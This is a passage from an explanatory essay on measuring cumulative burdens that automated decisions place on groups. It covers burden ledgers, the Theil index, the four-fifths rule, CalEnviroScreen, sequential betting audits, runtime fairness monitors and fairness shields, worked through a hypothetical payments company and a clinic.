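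More than 750 people commented on the case, most of them about their own lost accounts. Many said they could not appeal or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human review. Some said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. People with grievances are more likely to write in, so the comments reveal problems worth investigating but not how common they are.

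Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board set out principles instead of formal recommendations. Companies should publish the number of strikes that leads to a permanent ban, tell users what part automation played, and let them explain in writing why a decision was wrong. An appeal should not just rerun the same automated process on the same information. If the first decision came from a classifier that misreads a dialect, a second run would probably repeat the mistake.

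The Board also asked platforms to report how many accounts they disable, with separate figures for bans after a single violation and bans for accumulated strikes, broken down by region and language. These figures would help people oversee whole systems rather than individual cases, as the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called for. Researchers could compare bans per user across languages and track the differences from one report to the next. They would still need people who know the dialect to check samples and estimate how many bans were mistakes. A breakdown by language also would not show differences between groups who write in the same language, such as gay and straight users writing in English.

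## Which numbers measure a cumulative burden?

Meta's strike count records what has happened to one account, so comparing the burden on different groups of users takes more calculation. The same is true for the payments company. Its software holds 5 percent of transfers in group A and 7 percent in group B, and each customer makes 20 transfers a year. The two groups can look almost equal or very unequal, depending on the measure.

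### A burden ledger

A *burden ledger* lists every burden that each person has received, with its date, its kind and a weight for how much it matters. Person $i$'s total up to time $T$ is

$$B_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c} w_c\,b_{i,c,t}$$

where $b_{i,c,t}$ is the number of burdens of kind $c$ that she received in period $t$, and $w_c$ is the weight of each. If a hold has a weight of 1 and a frozen account a weight of 10, a customer with three holds and a freeze has a total of 13. For simplicity, the calculations for the payments company count only holds.

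If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average totals in the two groups, the group gap is $\mu_B-\mu_A$. The same totals give the ratio of average burdens $R$ and the share $S_g(k)$ of group $g$ with at least $k$ burdens:

$$R=\frac{\mu_B}{\mu_A} \qquad\qquad S_g(k)=\frac{\text{people in } g \text{ with } B_i\ge k}{\text{people in } g}$$

The gap and the ratio leave out how unevenly burdens fall within each group. Economists who study incomes often use the Theil index, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, which is zero when everyone has the same total and rises as totals become more unequal. It splits exactly into two parts:

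$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{B_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{B_i}{\mu}\;=\;\underbrace{\sum_g s_g\ln\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}}_{\text{between groups}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_g s_g\,\text{Theil}_g}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $\mu$ is the average burden per person, $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of all burdens, and $\text{Theil}_g$ is the index within group $g$. A person with no burdens adds zero to the sum.

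If the two groups are the same size and holds are independent, the measures change over ten years as follows:

| Measure | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap | 0.4 holds | 4 holds |
| Ratio of average burdens | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Share with three or more holds, B divided by A | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Share with no holds, B divided by A | 0.65 | 0.014 |
| Theil index | 0.473 | 0.054 |
| Part of the index between groups | 0.014 (3%) | 0.014 (26%) |

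In the first year, nearly all the inequality comes from luck, since some customers in each group have three holds and others have none. Over ten years the luck mostly averages out, and the difference between the groups accounts for about a quarter of the remaining inequality. A company that published only the Theil index could report that inequality had fallen by almost 90%, even though the gap between the groups had grown tenfold.

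The shares can mislead too. By the tenth year almost everyone has had three holds, so the ratio between the two groups' shares is close to 1. The ratio for clean records looks extreme at 0.014, but only about 35 in a million group A customers still have a clean record.

### Passing and failing the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which American agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an auditor borrows it for the payments company. If the favourable outcome is a transfer that goes straight through, the company passes easily. If the favourable outcome is a year without any holds, it fails:

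$$\frac{0.93}{0.95}\approx 0.98 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{0.93}{0.95}\right)^{20}=\frac{0.234}{0.358}\approx 0.65$$

Both figures are correct. The first compares the chances for a single transfer, and the second compares the chances for a customer who makes 20. Each further transfer multiplies the ratio by 0.98, so it drops below 0.8 at the eleventh. The rule doesn't specify a period because a job applicant usually faces one hiring decision. A bank customer, however, faces repeated decisions with no natural end.

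The company could object that even a tiny difference in hold rates would eventually fail the second test. If its software held 5 percent of group A's transfers and 5.1 percent of group B's, the ratio of clean records would fall below 0.8 after 212 transfers, or nearly 11 years. This is a good argument against choosing a period just because it produces a failure, but it is weaker when a customer's record over a set period has consequences. If the company gave a higher transfer limit to customers with a clean year, 36 percent of group A and 23 percent of group B would qualify, and the ratio of selection rates for that benefit would be 0.65. If the only consequence were a freeze after three holds, the relevant ratio would compare the shares of accounts that stay open, 83.9 percent for group B divided by 92.5 percent for group A, or 0.91.

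The rule's official standing is changing because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission says in its summary that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

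### Fairness along the way

If a group falls behind and later catches up, the final totals don't show the time it spent behind. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two countries that each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for the first two months, and country B gets the same for the next two. Under the other, each gets 10,000 a month. Both plans give the countries equal totals, but under the first, country B has no vaccine for two months while people fall ill.

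The paper defines four kinds of fairness, which differ in when someone compares the totals. Under the first plan, they would give these results:

| Kind of fairness | When to compare the totals | Country A's lead in doses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 |
| Periodic | At regular intervals, here every two months | 40,000, then 0 |
| Anytime | After every step, here every month | 20,000, 40,000, 20,000, 0 |
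| Bounded | When some condition holds, here after 60,000 doses in all | 20,000 |

An evaluator who compares totals more than once also has to combine the results. Alamdari and colleagues suggest using the average or the worst moment, among other options. Country A's average lead is 20,000 doses and its largest is 40,000.

Suppose a second round of vaccine follows, and this time country B goes first. If the evaluator records only the size of the lead each month, the second round looks as unfair as the first. If she instead records how far each country is above or below the average, country B's deficit in the first round and its surplus in the second cancel out. Alamdari and colleagues define an "overall unfairness" to each party that works this way. This measure suits burdens that a later advantage can make up for, such as night shifts, better than it suits illness.

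Keeping totals equal requires a record of past decisions. In the team's simulation of lending, a bank tried to give two groups the same number of loans while earning a profit margin of at least 10 percent. The team's learning program tracked only how many more loans one group had received than the other. It kept the totals closer than three other methods did, and all four met the profit target. Comparing loan counts makes sense only if the groups are about the same size and want about the same number of loans.

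*FairSense* measures how much worse a system becomes after its first day. If $F(s_i)$ is the unfairness at step $i$ of a simulation with $k$ steps, the average and maximum increases are

$$\text{AvgInc}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F(s_i)-F(s_1) \qquad\qquad \text{MaxInc}=\max_i F(s_i)-F(s_1)$$

The result depends on what $F$ measures. If $F$ is the difference between the payments company's two hold rates, it is two percentage points every year, so the average and maximum increases are both zero. If $F$ is the group gap, it rises from 0.4 to 2 holds over five years, so the average increase is 0.8 holds and the maximum is 1.6. An engineer who wants to detect distributional drift should therefore apply the formula to running totals.

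The researchers ran it on rates and scores in three simulated systems. In one, software estimated patients' risk of opioid addiction, and the gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.25 to 2.86 percent. The choice of machine learning model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in the maximum increase. In a simulation of predictive policing, the imbalance between districts grew from 0.7 to 21.5 percent, and the most important factor was how much crime came to light outside the predicted hot spots.

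In the lending simulation, the gap in approval rates grew less under a bank that maximised profit than under one that followed equal opportunity. The profit-maximising bank could still have had the larger gap, because both formulas subtract the starting level. A lender that begins with a wide gap and keeps it scores zero.

### California's index of accumulated burden

CalEnviroScreen is a public index that California uses to find neighbourhoods with heavy pollution and vulnerable residents. It covers about 9,100 census tracts and has guided billions of dollars of public spending. It measures conditions in places rather than decisions about people, but like anyone building a burden ledger, its designers had to work out how to add up things as different as ozone, unsafe drinking water and unemployment.

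August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), in *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, set out the method. For each of 23 indicators, a tract receives a percentile, the percentage of tracts with lower values. The percentiles form four averages: exposure to pollution ($E$), environmental effects such as nearby waste sites ($F$), residents' health ($H$) and their social and economic circumstances ($C$). The score is

$$\text{Score}=\left(10\,\frac{P}{P_{\max}}\right)\times\left(10\,\frac{V}{V_{\max}}\right) \qquad P=\frac{E+0.5F}{1.5} \qquad V=\frac{H+C}{2}$$

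where $P_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the highest values in the state. Environmental effects get half weight because a waste site nearby shows that pollutants are present, but not that anyone has come into contact with them.

One tract in Parlier, a town near Fresno, has averages of 64.57 for exposure and 40.96 for environmental effects, so $P$ is 56.7. Dividing $P$ by the state maximum of 82.39 and multiplying by 10 gives 6.88. The same steps give 8.78 for its population. The product of the two scores, 60.41, puts the tract in the top 5 percent of the state.

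Multiplying the pollution and population scores favours tracts that do badly on both. A tract with 9 for pollution and 3 for population scores 27, while a tract with 6 for each scores 36, although both pairs add up to 12. The main reason for multiplying is medical. In one study that August and colleagues cite, the association between long-term exposure to fine particles and heart disease was 50 percent stronger among women in poorer neighbourhoods. This supports some interaction between pollution and poverty, but it doesn't establish that a simple product is the right way to represent it.

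Percentiles put every indicator on the same scale but discard the size of the differences between tracts. A tract at the 99th percentile for contaminated water may be slightly worse than one at the 95th, or many times worse. The designers accept this because they trust the ranking of tracts more than the measured gaps between them, and because they want the score to reflect many high values instead of one extreme value.

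The index is also unsuitable for measuring change over time because it ranks tracts against each other. If pollution halved everywhere in California, every tract would keep its percentile. August and colleagues call each version a snapshot and warn against using the index to measure trends, since the data and methods change between versions.

### Choices that change the answer

Anyone who keeps a ledger has to decide how long a burden stays on it. Meta's strikes expire after a year, which amounts to giving older ones a weight of zero. A gentler method multiplies each burden by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every year that has passed. If the yearly gap is a steady 0.4 holds, the discounted gap after $T$ years is

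$$0.4\,\left(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right)=0.4\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.8$, the gap is about 1.8 holds after ten years, compared with 4 without discounting, and it can never exceed 2. The company could announce that the gap had levelled off even though its software still treated the groups as differently as before. Discounting is reasonable for a transfer that arrived a day late, but less so for a default that still raises the price of a loan. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, so copying its discount into a ledger would give the oldest burdens the most weight.

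The weights assigned to different harms can decide which group appears worse off. Suppose members of one group on a social media platform each lose two harmless posts a year to mistaken removals and receive six threats that the platform fails to remove. Members of another group each lose five posts and receive three threats. If a threat has $w$ times the weight of a lost post, the totals are $2+6w$ and $5+3w$, which are equal when $w$ is 1. The first group bears more if a threat is worse than a lost post, as most people would probably say. Publishing the weight at which the result changes lets readers who disagree about the exact weight still agree on the conclusion.

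It is harder to decide what counts as a burden when groups differ in their *base rates*, the rates at which the thing a system looks for actually occurs. Suppose 2 percent of group A's transfers and 4 percent of group B's are fraudulent, and the software holds all of them. It also mistakenly holds 3 percent of transfers in each group. A ledger of mistakes shows 0.6 holds per customer in both groups, while a ledger of all holds shows a gap of 0.4 per customer. The company can argue that stopping a thief protects the customer. But it should keep both ledgers, because counting only mistakes is a return to per-decision review and excludes justified burdens from the start.

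Base rates that change over time cause a different problem. Adding up each year's gap in approval rates would reveal nothing wrong with the bank that met equal opportunity in a bad year and in a good year but not over both. The *long-term benefit rate*, which Gohar and colleagues describe, first adds up the qualified people who were approved and all the qualified people, and only then divides:

$$\text{long-term benefit rate}=\frac{\text{qualified people approved, all years}}{\text{qualified people, all years}}$$

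For that bank, this measure gives 60 and 80 percent, a difference that yearly checks would miss. The difference is real, but the bank may not have caused it if there was less money to lend in the bad year.

Averages also depend on how the analyst groups customers. If half of group B's customers have 4 percent of their transfers held and the other half have 10 percent, the group's average is still 7 percent, even though the first half does better than group A and the second has twice group A's rate of holds. Treating the halves as separate groups would raise the between-group part of the Theil index from 0.014 to 0.069. Using smaller groups reveals more of these differences, but their averages are noisier, and an analyst who tries enough divisions will find a large gap by chance.

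People who drop out of a dataset are often those with the heaviest burdens. Suppose the payments company deletes customers with three or more holds from its ledger at the end of the year because it has frozen their accounts. The remaining customers average 0.82 holds in group A and 1.02 in group B. The gap has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 because the company excluded the customers with the most holds. CalEnviroScreen avoids the related mistake of treating missing data as zero. It gives a tract with no hazardous waste sites a zero for that indicator, but gives no score for it to a tract with no data.

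### Hunters Point

Hunters Point, a neighbourhood in San Francisco, is an example of how two defensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions. It has long been contaminated by a naval shipyard, including with radioactive material, and the clean-up has been slow. When California published a draft of the new index in January 2026, one tract's score had dropped sharply, and residents objected that the pollution had not gone away.

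Part of the drop was a mistake. OEHHA, the state office that produces the index, reports in *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that the draft left out some diesel emissions and a large producer of hazardous waste whose address was recorded wrongly. The office corrected both errors. But the tract's population had also doubled since the previous version, though its boundaries hadn't changed. The office thinks that better-off people probably moved into newly built homes, which lowered the tract's scores for poverty and poor health.

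In a simplified version, 4,000 residents have an average burden score of 60, and 4,000 newcomers arrive with an average of 20. The tract's average falls from 60 to 40, although nobody's burden has changed. An analyst who wants to know which places now have the most vulnerable residents should use 40. To find out whether life has improved for the people who lived beside the shipyard, the analyst should follow the original residents, whose average is still 60.

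The choice affects where money goes, because California uses the scores to decide which communities get priority for some of its climate spending. In 2022 the state let every tract that had qualified in 2017 keep its status, whatever its new score. That protects long-term residents from losing support when richer neighbours arrive, but it may direct money to places where most people no longer need it.

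Such large changes are unusual. OEHHA counted 183 tracts, about 2 percent of the total, that moved by more than 30 percentile points between versions, and 38 of these had previously ranked in the top quarter. New census boundaries caused most of the drops among those 38. The online map now marks sharp changes and includes advice to look for local evidence. The index can't show how the original residents of Hunters Point are doing, because it describes whoever lives in a tract when the data are collected.

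## Can a monitor detect and correct the drift while decisions are being made?

The payments company's burden ledger shows a gap only after it has affected customers. If the company learned earlier that its software holds 5 percent of group A's transfers and 7 percent of group B's, it could fix the gap sooner. A *runtime monitor* is a program that tracks a system's decisions in real time and estimates or tests a property of the sequence. A *fairness shield* also changes some of the decisions.

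### Why spot checks miss small differences

Suppose an auditor checks 200 transfers from each group. She can expect about 10 holds in group A and 14 in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A standard test at the 5 percent level, which raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the rates are equal, will detect the real difference in only about 13 percent of such checks.

For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, she needs a sample from each group of

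$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.1126}{0.0004}\approx 2{,}200$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two hold rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. The difference is squared, so detecting a gap of one point instead of two (5 percent against 6) would take about 8,200 transfers per group.

The formula also assumes that the transfers are independent. If the auditor samples all 20 transfers each customer makes in a year, and holds on the same account have a correlation of 0.2, she needs 4.8 times as many transfers, or about 10,600.

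### Why looking again raises false alarms

If the auditor repeats the test throughout the day as transfers accumulate, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. When the two rates are equal and she tests at ten evenly spaced times, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. With fifty tests it is about 32 percent.

A monitor that checks indefinitely, using a test designed for a single check, will eventually raise a false alarm. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) prove this for a fair coin in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*. After every toss, they calculate an interval that, taken alone, has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the coin's true average. Eventually, one of the intervals will miss it.

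### Testing by betting

A *sequential test* lets an auditor look as often as she likes. Ben Chugg and colleagues designed one for this purpose in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). The auditor starts with $1 of play money and bets that group B has more holds than group A. Each round has three steps:

1. She chooses what fraction $\lambda$ of her money to stake, using only the results of earlier rounds.
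2. She looks at one new transfer from each group. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be 1 if the software held the transfer and 0 if it didn't.
3. She updates her money $K$ by the rule

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\,\left[1+\lambda_t\,(h_{B,t}-h_{A,t})\right]$$

She wins her stake if the software held only group B's transfer and loses it if the software held only group A's. Otherwise her money stays the same. If she started with $1 and staked a fifth of her money each time, five wins and two losses would leave her with $1.59.

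If the two rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely and no betting strategy has an expected profit. Ville's inequality then implies that her balance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. She can therefore check it after every pair of transfers and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

At the company's actual rates, she wins 6.65 percent of rounds and loses 4.65 percent. The best constant stake is about 18 percent of her money, which would bring her to $20 after about 1,700 pairs on average, though one time in five it would take more than about 2,500. In practice she has to learn the best stake from earlier rounds, which slows her down. Chugg and colleagues use a standard online learning algorithm for this. The algorithm can also bet in the other direction, in case group A has more holds. The test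 remains valid even if the company updates its software along the way.

An alarm means only that the rates differ. With enough transfers, the test would detect even a difference between 5 and 5.1 percent, so an auditor who cares only about larger gaps should bet against the gap being within a stated tolerance instead of against exact equality.

### What a runtime monitor guarantees

A program can report the gap between groups so far just by counting holds. It needs statistics to estimate the software's underlying tendency or predict what it will do next. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) sets out a general framework for making these estimates. Its monitor reads one event at a time, such as a customer's group and the decision on her transfer, and after each event gives an interval that should contain the true value.

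The guarantee can take two forms. A *pointwise sound* monitor has at least a 95 percent chance of being right at any one moment, but over a long run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A *uniformly sound* monitor has at least a 95 percent chance of being right throughout the run, so someone can act on it at any time, but this requires wider intervals.

Henzinger and colleagues give formulas for both. To compare them with the tests above, suppose each monitor has estimated the company's two-point gap exactly, and ask how much data it needs before its interval excludes zero:

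| Method | Transfers needed per group | Valid at every look? |
|---|---|---|
| One planned test, 80% chance of detection | 2,200 | No |
| Betting with the best stake, on average | 1,700 | Yes |
| Pointwise sound monitor | 18,000 | No |
| Uniformly sound monitor | 99,000 | Yes |

The monitors need far more data because their formulas allow for decisions that vary as much as possible, whereas holds are rare and therefore vary little, but they also estimate the size of the gap. A company with 10,000 customers in each group would process 99,000 transfers per group in about six months.

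### Hidden information

Decisions often depend on what happened before. Henzinger and colleagues model a lender or a college as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. When their monitor could observe every state, it updated its fairness estimate in 13 to 54 microseconds on a laptop, depending on the fairness measure.

Monitoring is much harder when the monitor can't see part of the state, such as the applicants' credit scores. Suppose software rarely switches between two settings, one that approves 90 percent of applicants and another that approves 10 percent. Over many years it approves half. A monitor that assumed a constant rate might observe only one setting for months and report the wrong long-run average with high confidence. To avoid this, the monitor needs an upper limit on the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long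 it takes until the starting state has little effect on the current one.

In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the only available limit, about 170,000 steps, was very cautious. After 700 million steps, the monitor's interval still covered every possible value. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that reducing the margin of error on demographic parity from 1 to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations. No lender will have that many applicants, so this version is practical only if someone knows the system well enough to supply a much tighter limit.

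### Systems that change as they decide

Feedback loops pose another problem because each decision changes the quantity being monitored. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier monitor that estimates the current difference between two groups' average credit scores as a bank's loans change those scores. It relies on a *change function*, which specifies how much each event changes the average. If a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 1 point, it raises the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$.

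The monitor removes the known changes from each observation, averages the results to estimate where the group started, and then adds the changes back:

$$\text{estimate}_t=D_t+\frac{(x_1-D_1)+(x_2-D_2)+\dots+(x_t-D_t)}{t}$$

$x_s$ is the score of the applicant at step $s$, and $D_s$ is the total change in the group's average before that step. Suppose three applicants from a group of ten have scores of 6, 4 and 8, and the first two repay their loans. Each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. Subtracting the earlier changes from each score gives 6, 3.9 and 7.8, which average 5.9. Adding back the total change of 0.2 gives a current estimate of 6.1.

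The researchers tested the monitor on simulated loans from the Google team's software. It took about 3 microseconds per update, and its intervals contained the true gap throughout. It also detected the wider gap that the Google team had found under equal opportunity, without information about the bank's policy. In another simulation, an agency divided its attention among several places, and more attention to a place reduced incidents there. The monitor tracked the difference between two places in the chance of discovering an incident, taking about 28 microseconds per update.

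The monitor's change function is hard to obtain in practice. The simulation gave the monitor the exact number of points each repayment added and immediate data on whether each borrower had repaid. A real lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower has repaid, and the borrower's score also depends on her other debts. Researchers who simulate lending have to assume how loans affect scores, and this monitor needs that assumption to hold for real borrowers.

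### Tuning the alarm

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, write fairness rules in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data as they arrive. Engineers have also used RTLola for drones and computer networks. A rule can set a time limit, for example by counting only events within two years of a decision.

To prevent false alarms in the early stages, the monitor starts with a prior belief. If $k$ of a group's $n$ applicants have succeeded so far, it estimates the group's success rate as

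$$\hat\theta=\frac{k+\gamma\kappa}{n+\kappa}$$

which is equivalent to adding $\kappa$ imaginary applicants, a fraction $\gamma$ of whom succeeded. In a simulated hiring test, $\kappa$ was 24 and $\gamma$ was one half. If the company rejects the first woman who applies, the estimated acceptance rate for women is then 48 percent instead of zero.

The monitor raised an alarm whenever the rates for men and women differed by more than 10 percentage points. It raised none when the company accepted half of each group. When the company accepted 50 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the alarm stayed on from about the 85th time step.

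The right settings depend on the situation. Baumeister and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds of university seminar applications, with 100 students each, to compare random allocation with a method that tried to equalise men's and women's acceptance rates. With the monitor set to 80 imaginary applicants, random allocation set off 187 times as many alarms as the equalising method, but with 30, only about six times as many. Such simulations help a university choose its settings, but they don't limit the total risk of false alarms as the $20 threshold does.

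Baumeister and colleagues also replayed real records of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. Judges in Broward County, Florida, received its scores in 2013 and 2014 but made the decisions themselves. The monitor compared how often COMPAS had given high-risk scores to Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. Because COMPAS predicts behaviour over two years, nobody could count as a non-reoffender until two years had passed. The monitor then took less than a month to detect a gap of more than 10 points.

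The researchers consider the two-year wait a small drawback for software that courts may use for decades. But judges would have used the scores in two years of cases before the first alarm. A monitor that compared only the shares of high-risk scores could have started immediately, though it couldn't have shown which scores were wrong.

### What nobody can monitor without assumptions

No monitor can determine some properties of a system without making assumptions about it. Cano and colleagues prove this for the long-run average. Suppose one program never holds a transfer, and another holds none of the first million transfers and every one after that. Their records are identical for the first million transfers, but their long-run hold rates are 0 and 100 percent. Waiting longer does not help, because the change could always come one transfer later.

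A system can be fair until the date an auditor chooses and biased afterwards, because the company might retrain its software the following week or behave well only during the audit. Assuming a constant hold rate would solve the mathematical problem, but it would also rule out the change the auditor fears. Her best defence is to keep the monitor running and use its results to draw conclusions only about the past.

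Even then, a long fair record can hide a new bias. Suppose the software holds 5 percent of each group's first 100,000 transfers, then starts holding 7 percent of group B's. After another 10,000 transfers in each group, the groups' overall hold rates differ by only 0.18 percentage points. An auditor could instead start a new betting test every month. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent for the year, she would raise each test's threshold from $20 to $240. With the best stake, she would then need about 3,100 pairs on average to detect the bias, instead of 1,700.

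### Fairness shields

A monitor can warn the company, but someone still has to respond. A fairness shield sits between the software and the people it affects, and can overrule individual decisions so that the sequence stays within set bounds. Cano and colleagues describe a shield, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, that does this at the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the clinic must give the south side at least one of the week's last two early slots. For today's slot, the software ranks a north-side patient first because she is 5 percentage points more likely to turn up than the best south-side candidate. There is an 80 percent chance that it will also rank a north-side patient first tomorrow, by 20 points on average. Overruling the software today lowers the chance that the patient turns up by 5 points. Giving the south side tomorrow's slot instead would lower it by 0.8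 × 20, or 16 points, on average. The shield therefore gives today's slot to the south side. If today's difference were 30 points, the shield would wait until tomorrow.

The shield plans a whole period this way by working backwards from the end. If $h$ is the history so far and $c$ is the cost of changing the current decision, the expected cost of the remaining changes is

$$v(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\,v(h,\text{keep}),\; c+v(h,\text{change})\,\}\right]$$

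At the end of the period, $v$ is zero if the result is within the bounds and infinite if it is not. The shield avoids infinite values, so it never reaches a point where it can no longer meet the bounds. The calculation requires knowing how likely each future decision is, and the guarantee applies only at the end of the period. When the shield runs for one period after another, the guarantee for general group fairness measures holds only with high probability.

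A late correction has to be drastic, because one decision can change an average over $t$ decisions by at most $1/t$. If the north side has received 700 of the first 1,000 early slots, it would have to receive none of the next 167 to bring its share down to 60 percent.

### Energy shields

A shield that intervenes only at the limit goes abruptly from doing nothing to overriding the software completely. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a smoother version that intervenes at random, and more often as the record becomes less fair.

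Their example is a website that shows each visitor an advertisement from company A or company B. The two companies bid the same amount, so each should get half the space, but suppose the software chooses A 65 percent of the time. An *energy function* $\zeta(\mu)$ sets the probability of switching an advertisement when A's share so far is $\mu$. It is zero at a chosen *pivot* and rises on either side. If the pivot is 40 percent, the shield pulls A's share towards 40 percent while the software pulls it towards 65. The share settles at the level $\mu^*$ where the two forces balance. If $p$ is the software's own rate and is above $\mu^*$, this requires

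$$\zeta(\mu^*)=\frac{p-\mu^*}{p}=\frac{0.65-0.50}{0.65}\approx 0.23$$

At a share of 50 percent, the shield should therefore switch about 23 percent of the advertisements that the software assigns to A. That is 15 percent of all advertisements, the difference between 65 and 50. With a pivot of 50 percent, the shield would miss the target because it would stop switching advertisements at that share while the software continued to favor A.

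Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to the target in the long run, and they give an upper limit on the chance that it strays too far along the way. Their formula for this limit is very loose in the short run. For a fair system that should stay between 40 and 60 percent, it guarantees a 95 percent probability of being within the range at a given moment only after about 11,800 decisions, while a fair coin with no shield reaches that probability after about 100 tosses. When designing a shield, they therefore calculate the risk exactly for an initial period and use the formula only after that.

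The method also extends to two groups whose members can each be accepted or refused, as in lending. If the software's rate is unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions, which slowed convergence only slightly in simulations. If the rate keeps changing in unknown ways, no useful shield can guarantee convergence to an exact target, but a strong enough one can keep the long-run average within a range.

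Keeping rates within a range does not necessarily stop cumulative burdens from diverging. If a shield allowed the payments company's hold rates to differ by one percentage point instead of two, the gap between groups in total holds would still grow by 0.2 per customer each year. To stop the growth, the bounds have to apply to the totals.

### Why a fair policy needs memory

Suppose the clinic has one early slot a week and two patients who need it equally. Without a record of who got the slot in past weeks, the fairest policy is to toss a coin. After 100 weeks, one patient will typically have had about eight more early slots than the other. If the clinic records who got the last one, it can alternate, and the difference will never exceed one.

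Keeping track of each person's total takes more computation as the number of people grows. If five patients compete for the weekly slot, their totals can take about 1,000 combinations after ten weeks and 4.6 million after 100. A reinforcement learning program has to work out what to do in each of these situations, most of which will never have come up in training.

*Past-discounting* keeps the memory small by replacing each patient's full total with a discounted one, as in a discounted burden ledger. Each week the program updates it by the rule

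$$M_t=\gamma M_{t-1}+b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the latest burden and $\gamma$ is the weekly discount. If the largest possible weekly burden is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the stored number can never exceed 10, however many years the program runs. Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh, who study this method, prove that it limits the number of situations a program has to learn, regardless of how long it operates. A record of full totals has no such limit.

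The drawback of discounting is that older burdens barely count. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a late slot from a year ago has less than half a percent of the weight of one from this week, so a patient who waited repeatedly last year would get almost no compensation for it. The clinic can at least keep the full ledger for audits and use the discounted memory only to choose appointments.

### Training with a guarantee about later effects

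Shields correct a system that is already in use. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Aline Weber and colleagues try to prevent harm by checking, before a new model is used, how its decisions would affect people later. The check needs records from the existing model that include later outcomes, such as borrowers' credit scores a year after they applied.

The existing model made different decisions from the new one, so the method reweights its records. Suppose 100 similar people applied for loans. The old model approved 20, whose scores later rose by 30 points on average, and refused 80, whose scores fell by 5. The new model would approve 60 percent of such people. Each approved person in the records therefore counts three times and each refused person counts half, which gives an expected average gain of 16 points:

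$$\frac{20\times 3\times 30+80\times 0.5\times(-5)}{100}=16$$

The training program uses part of the data to find a promising model and the rest to test it. It releases the model only if the test shows, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that the later effects meet the fairness requirement. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. This limits the probability of releasing a model that breaks the requirement.

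The method measures the effects of loans, which the lending simulations assume. But it can't estimate the effect of approving people whom the old model always refused, because the records contain no such approvals to reweight. A lender with a strict cut-off would first have to approve a few applicants below it at random. The guarantee also assumes that future applicants will resemble past ones, so the lender would still need a monitor after releasing the model.

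### Obstacles to using these tools

Most of these methods require each person's group, and many organisations don't collect that information. They can guess from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make the measured gap between groups less accurate. Suppose the payments company's two groups are the same size and it misclassifies 20 percent of each at random. The hold rates would then appear to be 5.4 and 6.6 percent instead of 5 and 7, and a planned test would need about 6,100 transfers per group instead of 2,200. Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, so they could also distort the gap in ways that more data would not fix. A policy based on each person's own past burdens avoids part of this problem, since it can spare someone who has already waited three times, whatever her group.

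Shields can also treat similar people differently because of when they arrive. A north-side patient who asks for an early slot in March might get it, while an identical patient in April is refused because the north side is now ahead, even though neither patient caused the imbalance. An energy shield makes such reversals less abrupt but adds randomness, so two identical patients could get different answers even on the same day. This objection is weaker when the shield overrules only close calls, as the cost-minimising version tends to do. It is also unclear how the April patient's refusal differs from the late slots that south-side patients received for months. Laws that restrict decisions based on group membership may rule out some of these corrections.

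The most serious gap in the evidence is that none of it comes from use outside the laboratory. The researchers tested their monitors and shields on simulated loans, job applications, admissions and advertisements, and the closest they came to a real system was replaying old COMPAS records. Four of the five papers behind these results also come from overlapping teams centred on one institute in Austria. The tests show that the programs are fast and that their mathematics works when the assumptions hold, but not whether staff would respond to an alarm or whether software vendors and customers would adapt to a shield. The payments company could find out some of this at little risk by running a monitor silently for a year, recording when it would have raised an alarm, and having investigators check each case.

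## Who is obliged to look at the total?

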